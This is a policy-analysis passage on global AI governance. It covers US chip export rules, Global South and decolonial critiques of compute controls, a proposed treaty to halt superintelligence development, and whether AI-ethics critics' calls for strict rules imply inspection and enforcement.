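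The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, for a score of roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one. The rule also applies if the owner changes customers after buying the chips, and a data center already above the threshold has 90 days to obtain a license.

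A Malaysian data center company must therefore find out who ultimately owns its customers and limit what it rents to Chinese ones, regardless of what Malaysian law allows. The Malaysian government did not help write the rule. Anyone may send BIS comments until January 2027, but BIS does not have to follow them. Because chip controls now restrict whom foreign companies may do business with, the complaint about access becomes a complaint about who makes the rules.

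### New Delhi, Geneva and Shanghai

Fewer than one in ten frameworks for governing AI originate in the Global South, according to SAIIA's op-ed. Cai and Guan explain that formal equality has not changed this because developing countries have their strongest voice in bodies such as the General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding. They have the least influence where decisions have practical force, as in export-control arrangements, bilateral technology agreements and technical standards bodies. Standards meetings are open to many countries, but taking part requires engineers and lawyers whom small ministries don't have.

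Several official texts already promise equal treatment. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions, one led by the United States and one by China, that tied AI governance to development and to helping poorer countries build technical capacity. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, from October 2023, says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt the AI supply chain, an evident reference to American chip controls.

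Three events in 2026 were attempts to turn these principles into institutions or commitments. One was the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February, the fourth in a series of international summits that began in Britain in 2023. More than 80 countries endorsed the resulting New Delhi Declaration, which lists democratizing compute as an objective. The declaration is voluntary and does not require any country to sell or share chips.

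The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance comes closest to equal participation but has the least power over chips. Its first meeting opened in Geneva on July 6, where Secretary-General Guterres said that every nation needs a seat at the table. The General Assembly created the dialogue in August 2025, together with an independent scientific panel, and limited both to non-military uses of AI. Governments can exchange views there but cannot make binding rules.

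Eleven days later in Shanghai, Xi Jinping opened China's annual AI conference and presented a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil and South Africa, and the United States stayed away. Schoemaker observes that China describes the organization as inclusive and aims it at the Global South. But joining a body that one great power started and hosts does not guarantee a country an equal say in running it. According to SAIIA's op-ed, such initiatives have created more room for alternative rules, but none has added "a chip fabricator or a megawatt".

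Schoemaker thinks governments with few resources are being pushed to choose among rival blocs when they should be shaping the rules themselves. He also cites a proposal from the same two weeks by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American standards body, funded by the AI industry, to examine frontier models. In Schoemaker's view, advocates of drastic action treat a disputed forecast about AI as settled and then use it to dismiss ordinary rules as a luxury. He is writing about competition between blocs, but the criticism could also apply to a halt. Supporters of a halt can answer the charge about forecasting by saying that a serious chance of catastrophe is enough, but they would still need to explain why two governments should write the rules for everyone.

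Domestic failings also weaken some countries' position. South Africa used its 2025 presidency of the G20 to argue that developing countries should help write AI rules. In April 2026 its communications minister withdrew the country's draft AI policy because at least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated. Officials had used generative AI to draft the policy and had not checked the results. A more equal treaty would not by itself provide the staff that ministries need to negotiate.

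### Why a treaty led by two powers meets the objection head on

The strictest halt proposal would begin with a council of two members, the United States and China. Plan A would let a majority of countries ban a training practice, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power. The plan doesn't define bargaining power as computing power, but if votes were weighted by data center capacity, the United States and China would together hold about 86% of them. The remaining countries could not outvote the pair even if they all agreed, and those with few chips would have little say in the rules about chips.

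Starting with the United States and China makes practical sense because they have most of the computing power and are closest to building superintelligence, so an agreement between them would remove most of the near-term danger. A negotiation among more than 190 governments might not finish in time. Giving each country one vote would also be unfair, because Tuvalu would count as much as India.

This defense works for an agreement that limits only the countries that sign it. If the American and Chinese governments agreed to stop their own companies from training larger models, Kenya would have little to complain about and might be safer. But under MIRI's agreement, the coalition could also impose sanctions on countries that stayed out, and would deny them chips and chipmaking equipment. Those countries would have to obey limits that two others had negotiated or lose a technology on which their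 economies increasingly depend. The objection is much stronger against these powers over outsiders than against two countries going first.

The two powers would also need more help than such a council suggests. Carnegie's analysts describe how chip smuggling to China moved to Southeast Asia after the U.S. government restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023. They expected new restrictions there to push it on to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. Anyone enforcing a halt would face the same problem with hidden clusters and depend on customs officers, tax records and electricity companies in many countries. Governments that regard the rules as made by others have less reason to search thoroughly. Supporters of a halt therefore have a practical as well as a moral reason to offer other countries a real vote early.

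It gives those countries some leverage too. SAIIA's op-ed recommends that the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, bargain together for access to chips, since their national rules differ too much to merge. They could also demand votes in a treaty together. But China would be on both sides of that negotiation, as a BRICS member and as one of the two powers in charge.

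### The case for caution from the Global South

People in poorer countries may also have more to lose from advanced AI. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues make this argument most fully in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), published by a Canadian research center. The two lead authors have both worked with ILINA, an AI governance program based in Nairobi. The paper defines highly capable AI as systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. It excludes China and Singapore from the Global South.

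Their economic argument begins with cheap labor, the main advantage many developing countries have had in world trade. AI threatens office work that rich countries have moved abroad, such as telemarketing and IT support, and better robots could later threaten manufacturing too. Companies might then bring the work home and automate it. The countries that lost the jobs would earn less from exports, and most of the gains would go to the countries that owned the AI.

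Abungu and colleagues also fear deadlier wars. Africa, Asia and the Middle East have had the most armed conflicts in recent decades, and foreign governments already supply drones to the warring sides in Sudan. Abungu and colleagues expect outside powers to supply AI weapons in the same way, so poor countries could be harmed by weapons they cannot build. Governments with a history of repression could also use AI to follow dissidents around the clock, and many of these countries have weak courts and poorly enforced privacy laws.

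They add two risks that work more gradually. People in Brazil, India and South Africa report more trust in AI than people in most rich countries, which could make them easier to manipulate. Training also tends to give models Western values. In one study they cite, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave much more secular answers than its predecessor, and the researchers traced the difference to training on human feedback.

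A system that developers failed to align could kill a great many people, possibly everyone. Abungu and colleagues think this would be especially unjust for people in countries that neither built the technology nor received most of its benefits. They also point to many communities' traditions of caring for future generations.

The economic argument is among the strongest because it follows from how these countries already earn their living. The argument about manipulation is weaker because people who say in a survey that they trust AI may not obey it, and part of the argument depends on studies linking education to belief in misinformation. The claim about mass death rests on the same disputed reasoning here as elsewhere, although the unfairness described would be real if it happened.

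Abungu and colleagues recommend expert study groups, national policies on highly capable AI, and coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments, rather than a halt. They doubt that a poor country could protect itself through domestic law, because people could reach a banned model through a virtual private network and the data centers running it might be abroad. They said they knew of no Global South regulator that had investigated the use of AI. This was too pessimistic even in 2024, when Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, at least for a time. But few countries have a regulator that large companies take as seriously as Brazil's.

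If domestic law can't keep the danger out, an international agreement becomes more attractive. Supporters of a halt can fairly cite this work, but they can't count Abungu and colleagues as fellow supporters. Many of the harms would come from AI short of superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone would not save a call center in Manila, and Plan A's slowdown would still automate most work within about a decade. Weak courts are also a reason to design a halt carefully. A treaty that required every member to search for hidden chips could give new powers to the governments whose use of surveillance Abungu and colleagues fear.

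### How far these countries differ

Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that the Global South contains more than 130 countries. Cai and Guan sort these countries by what they can do and what they want from AI governance.

| Type | Examples | Approach to AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda | Farming, health, education and public services |
| Rule-balancing | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore | Flexible regional guidelines |
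| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia | Own infrastructure and influence over global rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean states | Rules adopted from outside models |

Their report was written for a forum at the Shanghai conference and is favorable to Chinese initiatives, so its account of what China offers should be read with some caution. But Cai and Guan's main conclusion, which is not especially convenient for China, is that these countries probably won't form a united third force in AI governance soon. They expect loose cooperation on particular problems, such as open models, data in local languages and the price of computing power.

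Recent diplomacy supports them, as governments take chips, models and rules from whoever offers usable terms. India hosted the summit whose declaration called for democratizing compute, and nine months later signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. Brazil helped found the Shanghai organization. Malaysia built its national AI program on a Chinese open-weight model, while Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica.

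Countries in the Global South would probably disagree with one another about a halt. The United Arab Emirates has spent heavily on data centers, which could lose much of their value if large training runs became illegal. India might object to a ceiling that stopped its companies from ever training a frontier model. Fiji has no such plans and might welcome an agreement that lowered the risk of catastrophe, provided it could still use existing AI. Nobody who says that the Global South opposes a halt, or needs one, can speak for all of these countries.

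Cai and Guan consider formal representation less important than whether developing countries can test models, supervise what their governments buy, assemble their own data and obtain computing power. SAIIA's op-ed, written from South Africa, similarly argues that whoever owns the machines sets the terms. Both may undervalue formal votes, since countries without large armies used their numbers to negotiate the international bans on landmines and cluster munitions. But major military powers stayed out of both treaties, as the op-ed's argument would suggest.

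### Objections to export controls and objections to a halt

The U.S. government limits chip sales to Malaysia and Brazil mainly because it fears that the chips, or access to them, will reach Chinese companies. If China joined a verified halt, that reason would largely disappear. Inspectors would check whether a Malaysian data center was training a forbidden model, not whether its customers were Chinese. But they would have a new reason to watch every country, because a dangerous cluster could be hidden in any of them. Governments that dislike choosing between the American and Chinese blocs might prefer such a system, or they might find inspections by both countries worse than licenses from one.

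The Diffusion Rule would have rationed chips to middle-group countries without capping the size of the models they trained. With 50,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed, a country could have completed a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about six days. MIRI's agreement would forbid any run above 10²⁴ operations, but the limit would also apply to American and Chinese companies. A country that objects to unequal treatment therefore has less reason to object to MIRI's agreement, even though it would restrict training much more.

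Even under equal limits, the United States and China would keep their existing models, their engineers and most of the world's data centers, and a long halt could preserve those advantages for decades. This gives countries like India or Brazil a reason to object to the halt itself, even if every country had a vote. Scholars who compare the chip trade with colonial rule make a stronger version of this objection.

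The poorest countries would lose less from a halt. Cai and Guan write that these governments tend to worry less about catastrophic risks than about agricultural warning systems, public health, schooling and digital identity. None of these needs superintelligence, and existing models can help with most of them. A halt that left existing models in use and allowed small training runs would interfere little with such plans, as long as clinics and ministries could still obtain the chips to run the models. These governments would then object most strongly to the licenses, inspections and chip limits used to enforce the halt, and to having had no vote on them.

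## The decolonial critique of compute controls

Decolonial theorists study how colonial patterns of power survived after the colonies became independent. Their work suggests that a halt could protect an unjust order even if every country helped write the rules, an objection that more chips or votes would not fully answer. The main decolonial texts on AI do not discuss halting superintelligence, so applying them to a halt means extending their arguments.

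### Data colonialism

Media scholars Couldry and Mejias compared the collection of data about people's lives to the colonial seizure of land in *Data colonialism* (2018), and extended the argument to law in *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019). Colonial powers took land, resources and labor, and the profits helped make industrial capitalism possible. Couldry and Mejias think companies now treat human life as a resource by organizing everyday activities to produce data. They insist that "data colonialism" is not a metaphor. The methods and intensity have changed, they write, but companies still take resources and make the taking seem normal.

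In their account, the companies that take data include Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as well as American companies, and anyone who uses a platform can be a source of data. A commuter in London is therefore also subject to data colonialism, so the theory doesn't divide the world neatly into North and South.

Couldry and Mejias's account of law is the part of their critique most relevant to a halt. It draws on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who defended colonial conquest. Schmitt admitted that European powers had not acquired the Americas lawfully. He argued that they occupied the land first and then built a legal order on the result, and he justified this by Europe's supposedly superior rationality. Couldry and Mejias reject the justification but see the same sequence today. Companies began collecting data on a vast scale, and laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation later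 limited some of the consequences without challenging continuous collection itself. They also oppose paying people for their data, because payment would help legitimize the taking.

One objection to calling data collection "colonialism" is that copying data does not use it up, whereas a farmer who loses land can no longer farm it. Google made a similar point when it called data "more like sunlight than oil", a day after a fine for privacy violations. Couldry and Mejias reply that this comparison leaves out the question of protecting people. In their view, constant monitoring damages the personal space that freedom depends on. That harm is serious, but it is different enough from losing land that "colonialism" describes it less exactly than they claim.

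### Decolonial AI and international law

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, apply decolonial theory to the AI industry as a whole. Two of the three worked at DeepMind. The paper uses the term "coloniality" for the power relations that outlast colonial rule, and it distinguishes metropoles, the countries or companies where power is concentrated, from peripheries, which have less.

One example Mohamed and colleagues give is data labeling, which companies send to places with low pay and weak labor laws, many of them former colonies. They acknowledge that this work also brings income and flexible hours. Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, add that describing AI as universal and objective hides this labor.

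Mohamed and colleagues also describe how countries on the periphery can refuse rules written elsewhere. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, because they did not think it represented their interests.

Scholars in the Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) school argue that international law helps sustain global hierarchies while appearing neutral. In *TWAILing AI Governance*, Mudeyi and Effoduh (2025) apply this argument to AI. They compare the rules that African countries adopt from Brussels or Washington to the legal codes that colonial powers imposed. They also criticize bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors and can discourage governments from passing data protection laws that would reduce those investors' profits.

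These investment treaties could also complicate a halt, although Mudeyi and Effoduh don't discuss a halt. A government that restricted a foreign-owned data center to comply with one might face a compensation claim from the owner. Many investment treaties have security exceptions, but even an unsuccessful claim could be expensive for a small country. A halt treaty could bar such claims.

Mudeyi and Effoduh support international rules on AI, including a UN treaty that would "actively redistribute authority over AI governance" and give the Global South fair representation in the bodies that set technical standards. They also want international law to recognize data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data from its own population. This would shift power from foreign companies to national governments, which could help citizens or make it easier for governments to spy on them. Mudeyi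 and Effoduh warn that AI surveillance in Africa and Asia often serves domestic elites.

### Who defines the danger

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, make the most direct link between these ideas and compute controls. They are Berkeley researchers, not decolonial theorists, and they write about export controls and reporting thresholds rather than a halt. The mirage is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute was used to train it. They argue that institutions in the Global North have led the securitization of AI and have defined safety in terms of frontier competition and existential risk. They write that the result for poorer countries is "enforced technological underdevelopment", because compute thresholds hold back local developers and leave them dependent on foreign software and cloud services.

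Compute controls miss many dangerous systems. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, on chips with about one-fourteenth the power of an Nvidia H200. Foreign suppliers also sell governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America surveillance tools that are not based on language models. People there may experience AI security mainly as biometric exclusion and automated policing.

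Gupta and Reddie's argument about surveillance is stronger than their argument about underdevelopment. A reporting rule that starts at 10²⁵ operations affects few developers in poor countries, although MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would affect many more. Governments could build a worldwide inspection system for the danger that worries rich countries most while doing very little to protect people elsewhere from the surveillance they already face.

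Mohamed and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the Asilomar principles, an early set of AI guidelines from 2017. These covered autonomous weapons and the safety of very general AI, but did not mention that people in conflict zones in developing countries feel such security risks first. They also describe how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before planning to use them in the United States and Britain. It chose those countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker. Mohamed and colleagues ask why the firm's conduct drew international attention only after it affected Western democracies.

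Decolonial writers also ask whose knowledge counts. The Global Center on AI Governance observes that one expected path, to human-level AI and then superintelligence, has dominated discussion of AI's future. People racing to build superintelligence and people trying to stop it often share this expectation. It could affect how a halt ends, since Scher and colleagues would lift theirs only if experts agreed. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) cites estimates that the United States has 50% to 60% of the world's top AI researchers and that Africa produces less than 5% of AI research. Unless the treaty reserved places for experts from elsewhere, researchers from a few rich countries could decide when everyone else might resume development.

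Some critics also question the motives behind the warnings. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the story of superintelligence to "particular corridors of power" and notes that the people who promote it most loudly are building the systems they warn about. Syed Mustafa Ali, a decolonial scholar of computing, argued in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (2019) that talk of existential risk from AI is a strategy, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical", for preserving white dominance.

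These suspicions apply better to company executives than to MIRI, which wants to stop the companies and would give up the American lead. The danger could be real even if some people benefit from the warnings. Abungu and colleagues, who write about the Global South's own interests, take the possibility of mass death from AI seriously. An essay published by the AI Now Institute makes a better case by arguing that institutions in the North largely set the research agenda on existential risk, although people in the South are more vulnerable to such risks, partly because of colonial history. On this view, the danger may be real, and the problem is that the people most exposed have little influence over the research.

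### Whether a halt would freeze the hierarchy

Together, these works support an argument that none of them makes in full:

| Step | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Compute controls make poorer countries depend on foreign AI services | Gupta and Reddie, about export controls and thresholds |
| Regulation can legitimize an earlier taking | Couldry and Mejias, about data protection |
| AI rules made by powerful states preserve their advantage | Mudeyi and Effoduh, about AI governance in general |
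| A halt would protect the present owners of advanced AI | An inference from the other steps |

The inference fits MIRI's agreement quite well. For example, DeepSeek's owners could keep running R1, while a Brazilian company would need about four times the permitted compute to train an equivalent model. Restrictions on research would also make it harder to reach the same ability with less compute. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar structure, since it recognizes only countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. As in Schmitt's account of land, the law would start from what the strongest parties already held.

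Much of what decolonial writers object to would also continue. Kenyan content moderators would still review disturbing material for low pay, since companies would keep their existing products. Police could still buy facial recognition, which usually takes far less than 10²² operations to train and so would need no approval. Companies would still need minerals for replacement chips. But demand for chips would probably grow more slowly, and companies would need fewer people to label data for new frontier models, so those workers would lose income without gaining any rights.

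It would be unreasonable to reject a treaty against superintelligence because it did not also reform labor law, since arms-control treaties rarely solve such problems. But MIRI's proposed halt might last for decades, long enough for a temporary distribution of power to become permanent.

A halt would also stop the companies that decolonial writers criticize from extending their lead. Without one, those companies could use their data and profits to build more capable systems, and poorer countries might fall further behind. For most of the world, a fixed gap would be better than one that kept growing. This is a reason to support a halt even if one doubts that AI will cause extinction. Scher and colleagues similarly write that people who are not worried about misalignment might support a halt because it would also reduce risks such as mass unemployment.

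MIRI also leaves some room for bargaining. Its possible conditions for ending the halt include a globally monitored AI development project, and it suggests that leaders might first require progress on the concentration of power. Governments in the Global South could ask for part ownership of that project, or refuse to lift the halt until they had it. But MIRI's agreement does not promise them part ownership or the power to prolong the halt.

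Effoduh and colleagues argue that international cooperation on AI is a duty under human rights law. They judge arrangements by who benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in standards and whether poorer countries gain capacity. They have not applied these tests to a halt. MIRI's agreement would do badly on voice. It would also do badly on capacity, because its research bans would limit what local engineers could learn to build. It would do better on costs, since the leading companies would give up the most valuable projects. The possibility of shared infrastructure might count in its favor on benefits, depending on the terms.

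The freezing argument is therefore a good reason to change who governs MIRI's agreement and how it treats existing models, but a weaker reason to let the race continue, because the race is widening the same hierarchy.

### Access that deepens dependence

More chips would not necessarily make poorer countries independent either. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review of research on language models, summarizes the digital-colonialism argument as a trade in which training data flows north and southern countries rent computing power back at premium prices. A country that gained access to chips only by renting them from northern companies would pay those companies more and become more dependent on them. Mohamed and colleagues quote the investor Kai-Fu Lee's prediction that developing countries would have to bargain with China or the United States for AI software and would come to depend economically on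 the supplier.

Mudeyi and Effoduh describe Facebook's Free Basics, which offered people in Africa free internet service, as a data-harvesting operation that deepened reliance on Western platforms. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute, the journalist Karen Hao warns that even calling countries in the Global South "data rich" encourages this kind of extraction. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports a fear that companies facing protests over data centers in the North will move them to countries where civil liberties are weaker.

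Formal ownership of a resource may not help a country much unless the country can control how people use it. Global Voices' *The AI divide* describes how a company registered in the Seychelles acquired nearly seven million internet addresses and leased them to businesses in China, Hong Kong and the Philippines. AFRINIC, Africa's regional internet registry, was supposed to allocate those addresses for the continent's development. A national allowance of chips could end up serving foreign customers in the same way.

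Decolonial writers propose different remedies. Effoduh and colleagues want phased access to compute and greater use of open-weight models. Mudeyi and Effoduh want local AI industries and more cooperation between African countries. Couldry and Mejias object to paying for data, and the same objection could apply if governments offered a share of compute in exchange for accepting the present system. But a country that refused every imperfect offer might lack the computing power to build an alternative. Access is more useful when it comes with local control, including the right to change suppliers.

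### Refusing AI altogether

None of these writers endorses a security-enforced halt. Mohamed and colleagues want AI researchers to examine their own assumptions and design systems with the communities that will use them. *The Silicon Conquistadors*, an essay on digital colonialism published by E-International Relations, quotes the statement on extinction and the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause as signs that many people in the industry share its concerns. A critic of digital colonialism can therefore take warnings about catastrophic AI seriously without supporting inspections and sanctions.

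Ali comes closest to rejecting AI altogether. In *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024), he suggests that AI may be colonial in itself rather than just a tool that colonial powers use, and so questions whether anyone can decolonize it. He ends with the Butlerian Jihad, the human revolt against thinking machines in the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, as a possible model for confronting AI. He offers no policy and does not say which systems people should refuse or how.

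Ali would have reasons to distrust a halt enforced by great powers. He cites Schmitt's definition of the sovereign as whoever "decides on the exception", and gives the United States and China as examples of states that place themselves above the law by obstructing a treaty on autonomous weapons. Under MIRI's agreement, the same two governments would initially control the council overseeing the limits on AI.

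## Whether AI-ethics critics can want strong rules and reject security enforcement

Most AI-ethics critics, unlike Ali, propose ways to govern AI. They want laws that bind the companies building it, and some want rules much stricter than any country has now. A supporter of a halt can ask how those rules would be enforced against a company determined to break them. If the answer is inspectors and sanctions, the critics may need some of the tools that make other people fear a halt.

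### What the critics ask for

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. They answered the 2023 pause letter within the month. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they blame the harms of AI on the people and companies that deploy it. They want regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. According to TechCrunch's *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023), they would also make developers disclose their training data and put the burden of safety on whoever builds a system.

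In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres go further and trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task, to seven overlapping ideologies and ultimately to eugenics. That history doesn't show whether the pursuit is right, but they also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on it. As Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* explains it, engineers test a product against the job it has to do, so they have nothing definite to test in a system meant for every job. Meta advertised its Galactica model as able to summarize papers, solve math problems and more, then withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks instead.

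Gebru (2026) argues again in *Frugal AI* that the general approach is "never going to be safe because you don't have a well-defined task". Her example is Whisper, OpenAI's general speech model, which doctors use to transcribe notes on patients. It has invented whole sentences, including one about a man killing people with a knife. She says older speech recognition made mistakes but did not make up passages of text.

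This claim is too strong, because engineers can test a general model for a particular danger, such as skill at hacking. But they can't test it for every danger, so a good result doesn't show that the model is safe. MIRI has a similar worry about unpredictable models but concludes that governments should stop the work, whereas Gebru and Torres appeal to the researchers.

Of these critics, the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, wants the toughest laws. Its June 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, proposes a "zero trust" agenda, in which lawmakers would not rely on companies' goodwill. They would ban the most harmful uses, regulate every stage of an AI system's life and stop the industry from evaluating itself. The institute also rejects the industry's drive toward large-scale AI.

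AI Now has since worked more on data centers. In April 2026 it published a toolkit for states and cities that want to stop what it calls rampant expansion. AI Now Institute's *AI Regulation* says governments that buy AI should attach "binding and legally enforceable" conditions. AI Now also signed a June 2026 letter to Congress, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The signatories supported transparency from the largest developers but objected that the bill would override state laws. In the copy published by Check My Ads, they wanted a "strong federal floor" that states could build on.

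Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, present the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group. They take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI as the sole focus of policy. They mainly criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. On that view, a 1% chance of losing a trillion future lives counts as 10 billion deaths, more than the number of people alive today, so almost no present injustice can outweigh it. Müller and Spielkamp reply that such probabilities are personal guesses and that basic rights cannot be traded off against them.

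Their criticism is good, but the case for a halt doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, though AlgorithmWatch can still doubt the 1% estimate.

In place of longtermism, Müller and Spielkamp want assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights, a say for the people affected, and "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", which they do not specify.

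The mildest program comes from a group of students and scholars at Stanford. In their 2026 manifesto, Critical AI's *Stanford, are you awake?*, they write that they are "not calling for a ban, a moratorium, or a return to analog". They want governments to treat AI as a normal technology, like electricity or aviation, with separate rules for each sector. They take the phrase "normal technology" from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventing a method is a separate step from putting it to use, and that organizations adopt AI slowly where safety is critical. If they are right, regulators of hospitals or banks have time to act after a new model appears.

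### What they have said about chip tracking and a halt

These critics have said almost nothing about security enforcement.

| Critics | Main demand | Chip tracking or a halt treaty | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stochastic Parrots* authors, 2023 | Disclosure and responsibility for builders | Silent | Wrote earlier |
| Gebru and Torres, 2024 | Work on defined tasks instead of AGI | Mention a call for strikes on data centers | Wrote earlier |
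| AI Now, 2025 and 2026 | Bans on the worst uses, outside evaluation, limits on data centers | Silent | Silent |
| AlgorithmWatch, 2025 | Rights assessments and public participation | Silent | Silent |
| Stanford group, 2026 | Rules for each sector, no ban or moratorium | Silent | Silent |

In their account of people who predict doom, Gebru and Torres note that MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky had endorsed military strikes on "rogue" data centers if nothing else would stop AGI. They present this as a sign of how extreme the belief is and do not discuss milder forms of enforcement.

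AI Now published *Artificial Power* four months before the October statement, so the report could not have mentioned it. The institute has had time to respond since, but its front page in mid-November 2026 featured nothing devoted to chip tracking or a treaty. The page featured a podcast on American policy toward China, work on data centers and a forthcoming report on corporate structure. The institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, had just distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". Her distinction suggests that AI Now would reject the usual reason for a halt, but it doesn't show what the institute thinks of inspections.

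AI Now also makes some security arguments itself. It objects in *Artificial Power* that companies use the idea of an arms race with China to win subsidies and escape scrutiny. But it writes that national security reasoning can help or hinder efforts to hold the industry accountable, and in April 2025 it announced a report on the security risks of weakened AI safety rules.

Some of these critics share more with supporters of a halt than either side usually admits. The Stanford group and AlgorithmWatch both insist that superintelligence is not inevitable. Müller and Spielkamp want societies to treat it as an outcome they can promote or avoid, which leaves room for a ban. They cite Yudkowsky's 2023 essay calling for a shutdown as an example of pessimistic technological determinism. That seems unfair, because someone who asks governments to stop a technology must believe they can stop it.

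### The charge of inconsistency

A supporter of a halt could put the charge against these critics as follows:

1. A strict rule for large AI developers does nothing unless someone enforces it.
2. Developers can gain a lot by cheating and can hide what happens inside a data center, so enforcers must be able to inspect them.
3. The critics reject inspection.
4. Their strict rules would therefore be empty.

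The critics would accept the need for enforcement. After the U.S. Senate held nine mostly closed "insight forums" on AI, Kak and Myers West, who lead AI Now, complained that the resulting proposals were "no substitute for enforceable law". The critics could also accept the need for inspection, because a company that cannot evaluate itself needs an outside evaluator, and a regulator who receives a description of training data has to be able to check it.

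None of the critics has rejected inspection, so the argument is wrong to claim that they do. Most objections to inspecting data centers come from writers other than AI Now and the Stanford group. The Stanford group lists mass surveillance and militarization among the harms of AI, so its members would probably distrust a regime run by intelligence agencies. But they also offer aviation as a model, and aviation inspectors routinely examine aircraft, workshops and maintenance records.

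The charge is stronger when it concerns enforcement across borders. Inspectors working under domestic law can enforce a domestic rule, but preventing a technology from existing anywhere requires inspecting other countries too. The proposals that explain how to do this rely on treaties, sanctions and intelligence agencies. A critic who wanted the worldwide result but accepted only domestic methods would need to explain how those methods could achieve it.

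### A banned training run moves abroad

Suppose the United States bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. An American company then rents 50,000 H100s in a country without such a law. At 40% of full speed, the chips would finish a run of that size in about two months.

A critic could say that a civilian regulator answerable to the courts is very different from a security agency, and could police a company that trains its models abroad without tapping cables or reading customers' conversations. The company would still have offices, bank accounts and executives in the United States. Congress could apply the ban to American companies wherever they train, just as American law already punishes them for bribing officials abroad. The regulator could require executives to certify where the company trains its models, and a court could order the company to hand over records from its foreign subsidiary.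 Employees who knew about the training run could report it.

Civilian enforcement does not guarantee much, though. The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, imposed the Fable ban in June 2026. Fortune (2026) described that summer's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as a policy with few rules and little transparency. The critics need published rules, notice and a right of appeal before an order takes effect, whichever agency issues it.

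American courts also lose most of their power if the company moves its headquarters and staff abroad, or if the developer was never American. The regulator could still keep the finished model off the American market, which would prevent many of the harms these critics care about. A hiring program can't discriminate against applicants in Ohio if no employer in Ohio can buy it. But a market ban would not be enough protection against superintelligence, which supporters of a halt think could endanger Americans from a data center in any country.

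A second defense is that lawmakers can put duties on a few large companies without controlling everyone's hardware. New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, takes this approach by requiring the largest developers to carry out enforceable safety plans, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025). In the example, the law would apply to the company even when it used rented chips, and the regulator would not need to know where anyone else's chips were.

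This would affect small groups. Gebru's institute is building its own cluster for about $400,000 to replace cloud services that would cost almost $2 million a year. That budget would buy at most about 13 H100s at 2025 prices, just under MIRI's 16-chip limit. But Gebru also wants small organizations to pool their resources. If two of them linked clusters of that size, they would have up to 26 chips, and MIRI's agreement would require them to move the machines to a monitored facility. A law covering only the largest developers would not apply to them.

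The company could get around a list of names by having its investors set up a new firm for the foreign run. Congress could respond by applying the ban to anyone who carries out or pays for such a run, and by requiring American cloud companies to report very large customers at home and abroad. This would move the law somewhat closer to hardware control, but reporting a customer who rents 50,000 chips is much less intrusive than tracking every cluster of 17. These measures would also leave a gap if a foreign company owned the foreign data center. The United States would then need to get help from the country hosting the data center or put pressure on it.

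Local limits on data centers need the least secrecy of all. Data centers are too large to hide easily, officials decide on permits in public, residents can object, and nobody has to find out what the chips are doing. In February 2026 two New York state senators introduced a bill for a three-year moratorium on new data centers, according to Center for Earth Ethics' *New York Weighs Moratorium on New Data Centers*. Food & Water Watch's *Comprehensive Report Details Case for Nationwide Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026) reported similar bills in about a dozen state legislatures by March and called for a nationwide halt to new construction.

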